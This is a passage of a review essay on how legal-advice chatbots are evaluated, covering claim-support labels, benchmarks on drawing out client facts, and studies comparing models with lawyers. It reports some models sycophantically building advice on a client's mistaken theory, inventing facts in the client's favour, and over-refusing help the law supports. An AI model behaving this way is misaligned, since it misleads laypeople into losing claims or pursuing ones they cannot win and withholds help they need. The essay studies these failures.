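Demanding an authority for every sentence would make advice unreadable, and most clients would never open the sources. Taranukhin and Shwartz avoid some of this problem by scoring only consequential claims. A claim is consequential if whether it is true would plausibly affect what the user does or how the user sees the risk, a deadline, a right or the need for a lawyer. The test for a public chatbot is whether a reasonable layperson might act differently because of the claim, while the test for a lawyer's research tool is whether the claim would need an authority in a memo or brief.

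"You have 30 days to file" is a consequential claim, but "deadlines vary, so check the local rules" usually is not. A definition is consequential only if the reply uses it to support advice. Scorers can also mark a claim as needing no legal authority, which seems right for the suggestion in the deposit example that the client send a written demand.

The reply doesn't always have to cite its sources either. Annotators link each claim to the authority it offers "or implicitly relies on", and one of the model answers in the paper passes every test without citing anything. The paper is less clear about how to score a correct deadline given without a citation. One of its formulas counts only the authorities that the system itself links to a claim, so that score might not cover a reply that leaves out its citations.

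### Labelling the relation between claim and source

After extracting a claim and finding its source, an annotator gives the pair one of seven labels. The examples below use the invented Tenancy Act and assume that the client was a tenant.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The source states the claim and its conditions are met | Section 12, for "the landlord had 30 days to return the deposit or list deductions" |
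| Inferential | The claim follows from the source by a legal inference | Sections 12 and 22 together, for "if you had received neither by day 31, you could claim double" |
| Partial | The source supports only a narrower claim | Section 22, for "you can claim double", with no mention of the condition |
| Contradiction | The source shows the claim to be false | The six-month rule, for "you have two years" |
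| No address | The source covers the topic but is silent on the claim | Section 12, for "a stain never justifies keeping the whole deposit" |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply in this legal context | Another country's tenancy law, for any of these claims |
| Unsettled | Authorities conflict or none decides the point | Two conflicting rulings on whether a text message counts as a list |

The reply cited section 40, on business premises, for the claim that the landlord owes interest. The section exists and concerns deposits, so the citation passes a check for existence and probably one for topic. Its label is harder to choose because two fit. "Partial" fits because the section supports the narrower claim that landlords of business premises owe interest. The paper gives the same label to the 30-day rule in the veteran's case. "No address" fits because the section doesn't mention homes.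 The paper uses "out of scope", which sounds the most natural, only for sources that fail on jurisdiction, date, forum, procedural stage or status, so the label doesn't cover a mismatch in the type of building.

Two lawyers could disagree about the label and still agree that section 40 does not warrant the claim. Only direct and inferential support count as warrant, along with partial support if the reply has narrowed its claim to match, and this reply told the client about interest without any such limit.

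Lawyers may also disagree in other ways that would change the score. One may accept a claim as a legitimate inference from a source, while a stricter colleague thinks the source doesn't address it. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* argues more broadly that many legal tasks, including question answering, may have no single accepted truth to compare an answer with. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that annotators should record the disagreement, and that a model should get credit for telling the user that the law is unsettled. The model can also make an argument that would probably lose in court, provided it states the current law accurately, presents the argument as an argument, and discloses the authority against it.

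This works for disputes about the law itself, but less well when the law is clear and the annotators disagree only about how much a source implies. Curran and colleagues' two lawyers reached a kappa of 0.66 on the simpler task of judging summaries of statutes, so agreement on how much a source implies should be lower. The paper also predicts this, and recommends publishing agreement separately for each kind of label.

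### Missing facts, refusals and dangerous deadlines

A model could avoid every unsupported claim by refusing to answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore score the response separately, using six acts: answering, narrowing the answer, asking for facts, warning, abstaining, and correcting a false premise. A good reply may combine several. When a user asks how many days they have to file a claim over a broken heating system, Taranukhin and Shwartz prefer a reply that explains that the deadline depends on location and other facts, offers general help with requesting repairs, and asks where the user lives and when the landlord received notice.

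The score compares the acts in the reply with those an expert would want. Suppose the expert wants the model to answer, narrow, ask and warn in response to the deposit question. The invented reply contains an answer, and it narrows the right to double the deposit by stating the condition, but it contains no question or warning. Both of its acts are wanted, so precision is 1. They are half of the four wanted acts, so recall is 0.5. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

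A veto sets the score to zero if a reply to a high-risk question states an unsupported deadline as settled law. The reply then loses its remaining score because it states the false two-year limit this way.

A further measure, the risk-weighted error, is the share of the total risk weight that falls on unsupported claims:

Risk-weighted error = (sum of the weights of unsupported claims) / (sum of the weights of all claims)

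The paper leaves the weights to whoever designs the benchmark. If low-risk claims count 1, medium-risk 2 and high-risk 3, then the 30-day rule, the double deposit and the time limit count 3 each, because deadlines and rights are high risk. If the interest counts 2 and the written demand 1, the total is 12. The double deposit (wrong section), the interest and the time limit are unsupported, so the weighted share of unsupported claims is 8/12, or 67%.

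Correcting only the section number would lower the error to 5/12, or 42%, and so would correcting only the time limit, which is by far the more harmful error. The results are the same because a claim's weight depends on its subject, not on how badly the model got it wrong. The veto makes up for this here, but a benchmark whose only published score was the weighted error would have the same weakness as LegalHalBench's exact statute matching.

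Publishing the separate scores therefore helps, as the paper recommends. *LegalHalluLens*, a study of 510 contracts, found that the same model's results on dates differed from its results on obligations and numbers by about 38–41 percentage points. Two systems with the same overall rate of 52% could also err in opposite directions, one omitting things and the other inventing them.

### What Taranukhin and Shwartz have tested

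The paper is mostly an argument, and its only experiment is a small pilot. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each: one that confidently stated a default rule or the user's assumption, a broad refusal, and a careful answer that claimed only what the law supported. They labelled the 18 answers, which contained 42 pairs of claim and authority.

All 18 answers passed the checks for existence and topic, but only seven were adequate. These were the six careful answers and the confident answer to the person who had lost to a private company and did have 30 days. The other five confident answers made unwarranted claims. The six refusals made none, but they failed because they withheld help that the law would have supported.

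The pilot usefully shows that the labels can distinguish such answers, but the answers were written to differ in these ways. No model produced any of them, so the pilot gives no estimate of how often chatbots make unwarranted claims. It also reports no measure of agreement between annotators, which is the information most needed to judge labels this fine. The paper proposes next testing several public systems on 20 to 50 questions, with two annotators for each answer. It says that its position would be weaker, and warrant scores less urgently needed, if the scores rarely changed the judgment reached using existing measures.

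Expert labelling also takes a lot of time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 expert hours for a first benchmark with 250 questions and 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claim and authority. That is about five minutes a pair, which seems optimistic for anything beyond a narrow field of law, and they accept that hard items may take longer. They compare their estimate with the more than 200 hours of professional review that went into LegalHalBench. But LegalHalBench scores new models automatically, whereas each new system tested for warrant produces new claims that someone has to extract and label. Models could do some of this work, though Taranukhin and Shwartz want lawyers to confirm the labels on high-risk claims.

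### Correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning

Scoring the support for a claim separately from its truth makes sense only if claims are often true but unsupported, or supported but false. In their survey, Hu and colleagues similarly separate the accuracy of a model's output from the quality of its legal reasoning.

*LexAgentHallu* tested 18 set-ups of AI agents, which work in several steps and can use tools such as legal search, on Chinese law. A language model judged the whole record of each attempt, including the intermediate reasoning, against a checklist that legal experts had verified. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of correct answers came with at least one substantive legal error, such as a misapplied source or an overlooked exception. This share ranged from 61% to 78% across the set-ups. An average of 37% of correct answers came with process errors, such as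 misreading a search result, and this share varied far more.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. The researchers kept a fixed-answer question from their source collections only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts. An answer counted as flawed if it contained even one error of any of 19 kinds, and some of the errors may have been in reasoning that a client would never see.

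Still, a bad reason for a correct answer can harm a client. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the tenant that the landlord owes double the deposit, but explains that the law punishes any unfair deduction. The real reason is that the landlord sent no list within 30 days. If the tenant repeats the chatbot's explanation to a friend whose landlord did send a list in time, the friend may sue for money that the landlord does not owe under the Act.

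## The view that advice fails when the client's facts are not drawn out

The friend would lose only because the landlord sent the list in time. A chatbot could have prevented this by asking about the list, without knowing any more law. People who share Lou and Shin's concern would therefore judge a chatbot by what it asks as well as what it tells the client.

### How a true answer can fail the client

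A client who leaves out a decisive fact can't tell from the reply that something is missing, because a correct account of the law reads the same whether or not it fits the client's situation.

Clients also arrive with mistaken theories about the law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese factory worker who signed a settlement for RMB 4,000 on the day of leaving hospital after an accident at work. The worker believed that pressure from the factory made the agreement invalid. A chatbot could have explained accurately when an agreement is invalid and still left the worker pursuing the wrong argument. The appeal court rejected invalidity but revoked the agreement as grossly unfair. Without the worker's knowledge, the factory had applied for official recognition of the injury the day before the signing, and a later assessment found a disability that carried far higher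 benefits. The worker's theory didn't depend on those dates, so a lawyer would have had to ask about them.

Instead of asking questions, a chatbot could state the conditions and leave the client to apply them, such as "you can claim double if the landlord sent no list within 30 days". This is often good advice, and it saves the client time. But the client may apply the condition incorrectly. Someone who received the list by email, for example, may think that only a letter counts. The chatbot must also have found the right rule, and in the worker's case, which rule applied depended on the missing facts.

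### The argument about people without lawyers

This affects many people. Lou and Shin cite figures showing that 27% of American federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer. In state courts, which receive about 20 million civil cases a year, the share is around three quarters. In New York in 2013, 98% of tenants in eviction proceedings had no lawyer.

Lou and Shin's premises are that lay people describe their problems differently from lawyers and that models perform worse on descriptions that differ in these ways. They support the first with the survey of judges, the drafting experiment, and fieldwork by O'Barr and Conley in small-claims courts, where people told emotionally compelling stories that did not match the legal arguments a judge needed.

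The evidence that such descriptions make models worse comes mostly from outside law. Lou and Shin cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in omitted details without saying so 41.1% of the time. They also cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason at length made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer questions with no knowable answer. Lou and Shin's own test did not cover omitted facts.

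They also make several predictions, which they did not test. They expect better legal reasoning to help mostly people who can supply a well-prepared question, so the gap between clients with and without lawyers may widen, and results for people without lawyers could even get worse. They think it plausible that models invent more law when clients use everyday words. They worry most that a model will accept a client's mistaken premise and build its answer on it, which they think is probably also the most likely outcome. They say that nobody had yet measured the gap between clients with and without lawyers across several areas of law.

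### Predicting verdicts from incomplete facts

A few months later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured part of that gap in *LexPilot*. They first asked 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, to read the facts of real cases for two minutes and then write to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, while the others included 68.1%, although their messages were nearly as long. The groups were tiny, and real clients don't have to memorise their own disputes. Still, the results suggest that lay people choose the wrong details rather than simply writing less.

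Zhang, Li and colleagues then gave three leading models consultations that lacked essential facts. The models explicitly pointed out the missing facts to the user in only 4.2–7.3% of replies. They predicted the verdict outright in 34.4–41.3%, and in another 19.7–32.0% they gave general advice without discussing how the missing details might affect it.

For the main test, the researchers had a model write two consultations for each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one with the facts that decided the dispute and one without them. Legal experts checked and corrected the consultations. The tested model predicts whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the client's claims. The score is a weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the court and penalizes confusing a supported claim with a dismissed one most heavily. In a third condition, the model starts from the incomplete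 consultation but can question a simulated client for up to three rounds.

| Model | Incomplete facts | After questioning | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.348 | 0.386 | 0.469 |
| LawLLM-7B, a Chinese legal model | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.218 |

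Questioning helped eight of the ten models tested, but the scores afterwards were still 23.84% lower, on average, than with complete facts.

These results support part of Lou and Shin's prediction. The models that score highest with complete facts also tend to lose the most when facts are missing. Claude Opus 5's score drops by 0.215, compared with 0.121 for Qwen3.8-Max and 0.057 for LawLLM-7B. Better models therefore seem to widen the gap between a well-prepared question and a poor one. But they also tend to score higher on the poor one, so these results show no sign that progress makes things worse for people without lawyers. However, the results compare models at a single time, and the incomplete consultations always omit something decisive, which real clients sometimes include.

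Asking questions helps only when they bring out the decisive facts. When the researchers required a question, Claude Opus 5 failed to ask a relevant and answerable one in 25.8% of consultations, even with two attempts. They also built dialogues in which the model's questions did or did not bring out the decisive facts. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.532 after questions that did and 0.373 after questions that did not, which is worse than the 0.428 it scored without asking anything. The other two models in this experiment showed the same pattern. Perhaps a longer conversation makes the facts look complete when they aren't, and a client who has answered several questions may well think they are complete too.

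### LeCoDe and the questions lawyers ask

To score a model's questions, researchers need to know what it should have found out. *LeCoDe* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) determines this from 3,696 real consultations on Chinese short-video platforms, where licensed lawyers advise people in public as legal education. In one, someone writes only that a friend is in detention for theft. Before giving advice, the lawyer asks what the friend stole, how much the police think it is worth, and whether there are earlier convictions.

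The average consultation has about 30 turns. Annotators with a legal education listed the key facts in each consultation, which averaged about nine, rated their importance from 1 to 3, and summarised the lawyer's advice as the reference answer. A language model plays the client and is given these facts. The tested model receives the client's opening message and can ask one question per round, for up to ten rounds, before giving advice. The simulated client reveals at most three facts per reply, and answers "I don't know" if the list doesn't contain the answer.

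The benchmark has 12 metrics:

- **Clarification (five metrics):** the share of key facts the model obtained (recall), the same share weighted by importance, the share obtained in the first five rounds, whether the more important facts came out earlier, and the number of rounds.
- **Advice (seven metrics):** two automatic measures of similarity to the reference answer, and a language model's ratings for professionalism, fluency, completeness, satisfaction and safety.

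The same language model also gives the advice an overall score.

| Model | Key facts obtained | Rounds | Overall advice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.9% | 4.9 | 58.1% |
| Qwen-max | 39.8% | 10 | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 6.3 | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 10 | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 53.8% | 9.2 | 59.4% |

The abstract of *LeCoDe* gives GPT-4's advice score as 59.1%, one point higher than the figure in its results table. GPT-4 obtained only about a third of the key facts and stopped after about five of its ten rounds. The models tested are now old, since the paper's first version dates from May 2025 and its GPT-4 from April 2024.

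The advice scores don't fit well with the view that good advice depends on drawing out the client's facts. DeepSeek-R1 obtained fewer key facts than GPT-4 or Qwen-max but had the best advice score of the three. The missing facts may have mattered less than the view implies, but it seems more likely that a fluent and thorough general answer can score well on professionalism, completeness and safety even if it isn't tailored to the client. Three legal experts also rated a sample of the advice, and their agreement rate with the model's ratings was 0.868, so human readers may score such answers almost as generously.

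Models can learn to ask better questions. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that a stronger model had written, one for each key fact. This raised its recall from 31.1% to 53.8%, while training on the lawyers' actual words raised it only to 37.2%. A version trained to cover several facts with one question reached 51.0% in 6.6 rounds. Some of the gain may reflect adaptation to the test, because the training questions and the score both come from the same kind of fact list. The list also contains only facts that came up in the original conversation, so a model gets no credit for a sensible question that the lawyer never asked.

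### DLawBench and the client's version of events

DLawBench goes further by giving the client mistaken beliefs as well as missing facts. Its 461 cases come from published court opinions, 264 Chinese and 197 American. A team of 25 legal annotators wrote two versions of each fact, for a total of 5,532 pairs, or about 12 per case. The client-belief version uses the first person and everyday language to reflect what the party told the court. The court-record version states what the court found and, where the two conflict, why the client's belief is wrong or incomplete. In the average case, the court corrected, narrowed or rejected the client's version of about 69% of the facts.

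The tested model is given only the jurisdiction and the client's opening statement. It has up to ten turns to question the client and must then write a closing memo analysing the case. It is instructed to treat the client's account as a belief and to watch for inconsistencies and omissions. An ordinary user would be unlikely to give such instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the client and is given only the client-belief version. The annotators made sure that a lawyer could discover the client's errors, or reasonably infer them, from other facts the client knows.

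Each case runs four times, with the client's manner changed but not the facts:

- **Cooperative** clients are calm, organised and willing to provide information.
- **Dependent** clients are anxious and hesitant, and want the lawyer to tell them what to do.
- **Withdrawn** clients distrust the lawyer, give very short answers and avoid sensitive questions.
- **Adversarial** clients are blunt and push back when the lawyer questions their account.

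A panel of three language models then scores the dialogue and memo on five metrics, excluding any judge from the same company as the tested model. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 26 models, and closed models took the top seven places.

| Metric | What it measures | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact coverage | Share of the listed facts whose topic the memo discusses | 0.837 |
| Inquiry | Share of the experts' listed questions and checks that the model carried out | 0.576 |
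| Fact resolution | Share of the listed facts that the memo treats in line with the court record | 0.583 |
| Issue resolution | Share of the experts' listed legal points that the memo addresses | 0.541 |
| Fidelity | Share of the memo's factual claims and inferences with a basis in the dialogue or case facts | 0.934 |

The elicitation score is the average of fact coverage and inquiry, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.707. The headline score, resolution, is the average of fact resolution and issue resolution, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.562. The elicitation score slightly overstates how well a model draws out the facts, because a memo gets full credit for covering a fact even if it repeats the client's mistaken version. Inquiry is closer to what a lawyer would mean by elicitation, and GPT-5.5 missed more than 40% of the listed questions and checks.

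However, some of these items are unsuitable for a conversation with a client. In an American case about police who failed to enforce a restraining order, the experts' list includes subpoenaing phone records and deposing the officers, which a lawyer might do months later. This may be one reason GPT-5.5's inquiry score is lower for American cases (0.518) than for Chinese ones (0.635).

In DLawBench, models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. The drop was mainly in elicitation and resolution, as one would expect if missing facts weaken the analysis. Adversarial clients made much less difference, perhaps because a client who argues with the lawyer still provides information. Models are therefore weakest with people who are unsure what matters or afraid to say it. Such people may be especially likely to ask a chatbot instead of a lawyer, though DLawBench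 has no evidence on that.

### A faithful memo about the wrong claim

In one of the Chinese cases, a dependent client believed an employer had underpaid a year-end bonus by treating the client as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about the contract, the performance rules, the job changes and the salary records, using eight of its ten turns. Its memo scored 0.950 for fact coverage and 1.000 for fidelity. But it scored 0.100 for fact resolution, and 0 for issue resolution because it addressed none of the legal points on the experts' list.

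A lawyer would have needed to settle four questions before telling the client to pursue the money:

- Did any contract or policy entitle the client to the bonus?
- Did the job title determine the amount?
- Was the salary figure on the pay slip a promise to pay or only an accounting entry?
- Was the affiliated company that later employed the client a separate employer?

The memo instead treated the dispute as one about unpaid wages and an unauthorised change of position. It described the pay slip as strong evidence that the employer had acknowledged a debt, and discussed time limits and preserving evidence at length. That advice would be useful to someone with a good claim, but this client probably had a bad one and needed to hear why before spending money on it.

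Zhang, Shi and colleagues consider this an example of sycophancy. In ordinary conversation, sycophancy often means telling users that they are right. It can be harder to notice in a consultation, because the model can start from the client's theory and use its legal knowledge to support it without ever saying that it agrees. Its questions can also support the theory. For instance, a model may ask for documents to prove that the client's position never changed, when it should ask whether it did.

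Checking the memo against the dialogue cannot detect this error. The fidelity score counts a claim as supported if it has a basis in the case facts or in the dialogue, which includes everything the client said. If the client says that the pay slip proves the debt and the memo relies on this, the claim counts as supported. A check of the law could miss the error too, since the rules on unpaid wages may be real, current and correctly described. The error can be found only by comparing the memo with the court record, and someone who consults a chatbot before a dispute reaches court has no such record.

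The warning sign in DLawBench is therefore a memo with high fact coverage and low fact resolution. On average, about 30% of the facts that GPT-5.5's memos covered did not match the court record in substance. Not all of these mismatches are sycophancy, because a model can also muddle a date or misunderstand the law. In the bonus case, Claude Opus 4.6 may have misunderstood when employers owe bonuses. Running the case again with the employer as the client could test this. If the memo then argued that nobody had promised a bonus, the model knew the law and had applied it to fit the client's account. DLawBench gives each case only one client, so it can't separate these explanations.

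A different failure occurred with a withdrawn client who complained that an online post had violated a child's rights. The client avoided questions about whether the photograph was masked and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse alleged in the post. Kimi-K2.6 filled these gaps in the client's favour, writing that the post showed the child's face and real name and that the allegation was fabricated. It scored 0 for both fact and issue resolution. Fidelity was 0.777, lower than in the bonus case, because some of these details were not in the dialogue. Checking against the dialogue can therefore catch facts that the model invents, but not mistakes that the client supplies.

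### How far the scores apply to real clients

The choice of cases probably makes models look worse than they would with ordinary clients. The annotators usually cast as the client a party whose position the court had at least partly rejected. A model that tends to accept the client's account will do badly on such cases, but it would do better with tenants and employees whose complaints are mostly sound. Published opinions also overrepresent disputes that were hard enough to reach a judge.

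Using the court's decision as the standard also introduces some hindsight. In the restraining-order case, an appeals court found that the town had denied the woman due process, but the Supreme Court later held that she had no constitutionally protected interest in enforcement. The benchmark treats her belief as mistaken, which is correct under current law, but a lawyer who met her before the Supreme Court ruled could reasonably have thought she would win.

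All the American cases come from federal courts, so they include few of the problems that people usually bring to a chatbot. The Chinese cases are closer to those problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.652 for resolution on family and inheritance cases and 0.526 on employment and social security cases. No human lawyers took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be after asking a withdrawn client ten questions.

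The simulated clients keep to their roles well enough that annotators matched 96.9% of short dialogue extracts to the right style. This shows that the four styles are distinct, but not that real people behave this way. A real client may be open about money and evasive about family, or change a story halfway through, whereas the simulated clients are told to stay consistent. Real clients can also upload a tenancy agreement or a pay slip. DLawBench provides no documents or legal search, so a model might write a better memo in practice. Legal search would not reveal whether a landlord had sent a list, but a document from the client might.

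The scores also depend on a panel of models acting as judges. Legal experts checked 422 of the panel's decisions on inquiry and issue resolution, and the panel matched the experts' majority verdict 95.5% of the time. That is good evidence that the panel judges those two metrics well, but the experts did not check fact coverage, fact resolution or fidelity, and the case for sycophancy depends on comparing them. Agreement may be lower on these metrics, because deciding whether a memo corrected a client's belief or only mentioned it seems harder than deciding whether a model asked for a document.

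### The deposit reply and its three missing questions

The invented reply about the deposit included none of the three questions needed, which were about the landlord's list, the date, and whether the client was a tenant or a lodger. If those three questions are the experts' full list, the reply's inquiry score is 0 out of 3. Under LeCoDe's rules, none of the three missing facts would count as obtained before the advice was given.

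If someone corrected every legal error in the reply, it would cite section 22 for the double deposit, give six months as the time limit and leave out the interest. All its citations would then pass LegalHalBench's statute test, but its inquiry score would still be 0.

Suppose also that the client was a tenant whose landlord emailed a list of deductions after three weeks, and that it is now October. The client ignored the email because it wasn't a formal letter, and believes the landlord never sent a list. The client has no right to double the deposit, and any claim expired in September. A chatbot that asked only "did the landlord send you a list?" would get the wrong answer. It would have to ask whether the landlord had sent anything about the deposit, including emails and texts. If it accepted the client's belief and drafted a demand for double the deposit, the draft would match the conversation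 and cite the right section, but the client would be demanding money the landlord doesn't owe.

The corrected reply would still be somewhat useful, because it states the six-month limit, which a client who knows the date can apply. An inquiry score of 0 is too harsh in that respect. It fits the original reply better, because a client who believes the limit is two years has no reason to check the date.

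## The view that models should be compared with the help people otherwise get

The harm from the false two-year limit depends on what the client would have done without the chatbot. Someone who would have phoned an advice line in April loses a good claim by waiting until winter. But a client who would otherwise have written the deposit off loses nothing, and may even get the money back if the written demand the chatbot suggested works. People who hold the fourth view therefore compare a model with the help its users would otherwise have had, which might be a solicitor, a friend, a website or no help at all.

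### The case for a human baseline

An error rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to use a model, because the help people would otherwise get also contains errors. Curran and colleagues found hallucinations in 54% of responses about Los Angeles, London and Sydney, but they didn't ask solicitors or advice-line volunteers the same questions. If a volunteer with ten minutes and a search engine misdescribed the statute just as often, the 54% rate would be a poor reason to prefer the volunteer.

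Lawyers make mistakes too. One participant in the JUSTICE survey used a chatbot to question the work of a solicitor who had checked a building's height on Google Maps. Many people can't get a lawyer at all, like almost all the New York tenants who faced eviction in 2013, so it doesn't help them that a lawyer would give better advice.

The same argument comes up in disputes about who may give legal advice. Most American states let anyone provide general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom explains that this rule exists to maintain the quality of legal services, but that it also limits access and can protect lawyers' earnings. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott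 and colleagues (2026) want regulators to protect the public from chatbots' advice, but they cite research finding that lawyers complain about unlicensed advice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries to consumers in a year.

AI companies have moved towards letting their models give more advice. Escher and colleagues note that in its 2023 guidance, Anthropic told its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to a brilliant friend who has a lawyer's knowledge.

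### Law professors' answers against two models

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, ten of each of four types:

- what a case or a section of a code says
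- what a legal doctrine means
- how the law applies to invented facts
- why the law has a particular rule

One of the questions with invented facts is whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway through.

Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, spending about three minutes on each and usually doing no research. Two Google systems answered all 40 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on its training, while NotebookLM could also use the casebook. The researchers told both systems to match the length of the professors' answers, ideally about 90 words. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, choosing the one in each pair that they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers and could not declare a tie.

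The main result is a win rate:

Win rate = (comparisons that a writer's answers won) / (comparisons in which they appeared)

Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with the professors and NotebookLM won 74.75%, averaging 75.33%. The best professor won 51.15% of comparisons with the models, and the worst won 2.96%. Every professor preferred the models' answers more often than not. The models did about as well on questions with invented facts as on the other types of question.

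Win rates can mislead if some writers faced stronger opponents than others, so the researchers also used a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each writer a strength *s* and estimates the chance that writer A beats writer B as 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)). Gemini ranked first in strength, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

A win rate does not measure correctness. Suppose a model and a professor both answer 100 questions correctly, and judges prefer the model's explanation in 75 of them. The model's win rate is 75%, but it would be the same if every answer were wrong and judges still preferred the model's in 75 cases. Judges in this study were told to consider doctrinal accuracy, along with clarity and usefulness to students, so accuracy probably influenced their choices. But nobody scored accuracy separately, even though the professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear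 answer.

Style may account for some of the preference, since answers won more often when they were longer or harder to read. But the models won more often than Salinas and colleagues estimated they would have on features such as length, readability and tone alone, so the content probably helped too. These features are only counts of words and phrases, however, and can't capture everything that makes an answer sound authoritative.

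Salinas and colleagues also conclude that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more often than the minimum that the win rates imply. But that minimum is easy to exceed, because two professors who each preferred Gemini 74% of the time and otherwise chose independently would agree in about 62% of cases (0.74² + 0.26²). The professors agreed about 65% of the time on questions with invented facts, which are the closest to a client's problem. The evidence for a shared standard is much stronger on questions about why a rule exists, where they agreed about 77% of the time.

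Judges in the study could flag answers so poor that they would harm a student's learning, which is the closest the study comes to measuring an error rate. For each answer, the researchers calculated the share of judges who flagged it, then averaged these shares. The average was 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors, whose individual rates ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%. The best professor did better than either model on this measure, and some professors did far worse.

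These percentages don't carry over to legal advice. A muddled but correct explanation can harm a student's learning without costing anyone money, and the student has the rest of the course to discover a mistake. The professors were also writing quickly and from memory, whereas a lawyer unsure of a time limit would look it up. Still, the result shows that models can match experts at short explanations of well-known law. The models have probably improved since the professors judged them in August 2025. When Salinas and colleagues later used a language model as the judge, it ranked every newer model they tried above the average professor.

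### Lawyers with two weeks to do research

In *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, gave lawyers a better chance to do well. They had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions about American law with reference answers, and another firm provided experienced lawyers to answer them. In July 2025, Vals AI put the same questions to ChatGPT and three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who had written it.

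Accuracy made up half of the total score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The products' totals ranged from 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the three legal products averaged 80%, and the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

An accuracy of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. Evaluators gave each answer up to three points:

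| Points | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Correct, with at most minor omissions |
| 2 | Correct conclusion, but with minor errors or gaps |
| 1 | Broadly correct, but with errors or gaps that make the whole answer doubtful |
| 0 | Wrong, or no answer |

A product could score 80% by answering 80% of the questions perfectly and the rest wrongly, or by earning the full three points on 40% of its answers and two points on the other 60%. Someone who can't check the law would be much safer with the second kind of product.

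The lawyers received fewer zeros than the products, and more often gave a correct but short answer that left out something in the reference answer. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18%, while the products scored 80–100%. The lawyers had described the basic rule and one court ruling but hadn't properly explained the exceptions. That omission would be serious for a trade association that falls within an exception, but not for a charity that doesn't. Part of the nine-point gap in accuracy therefore reflects the lawyers' shorter answers rather than more errors.

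The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI puts this down to their grasp of context, their handling of several jurisdictions and their judgment in bringing sources together. One question asked what a buyer in California can do if "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers realised that it was about securities and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, because some took it to be about real estate and some missed the right provisions. But the lawyers' lead was usually small, averaging 9 percentage points on the individual questions where they did better. The products' average score was higher on 150 of the 200 questions, by a mean of 31 points.

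The results may make AI look better than it is, because Vals AI tests a product only with the company's consent and lets the company withdraw before publication. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, two of the largest legal research companies, did not take part, and that vLex withdrew. Vals AI does not appear to have published a newer edition of the legal research study, so the latest results describe ChatGPT as it was in mid-2025.

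### Readers who don't know who wrote the advice

Good advice helps only if people act on it. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 288 people in the UK. They collected short advice from GPT-4o and from a specialist lawyer on each of 18 problems in traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions from a Reddit forum. In the first two experiments, participants read the model's advice on nine problems and lawyers' advice on the other nine, and rated their agreement with the statement "I would feel confident acting on the advice provided" from 1 to 9.

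| Experiment | Participants | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, participants were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. The difference was statistically significant both times but small, at half a point and then a quarter of a point. When participants knew the source, the difference was not significant. In the third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each piece of advice. They did slightly better than chance, with a 59% probability of ranking a lawyer's text as more likely than the model's to have come from a lawyer.

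The model's advice was shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) but harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They did not check whether any of the advice was accurate, but one example gives reason for caution. A client wrote that his father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated this name and explained what the section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and advised on that.

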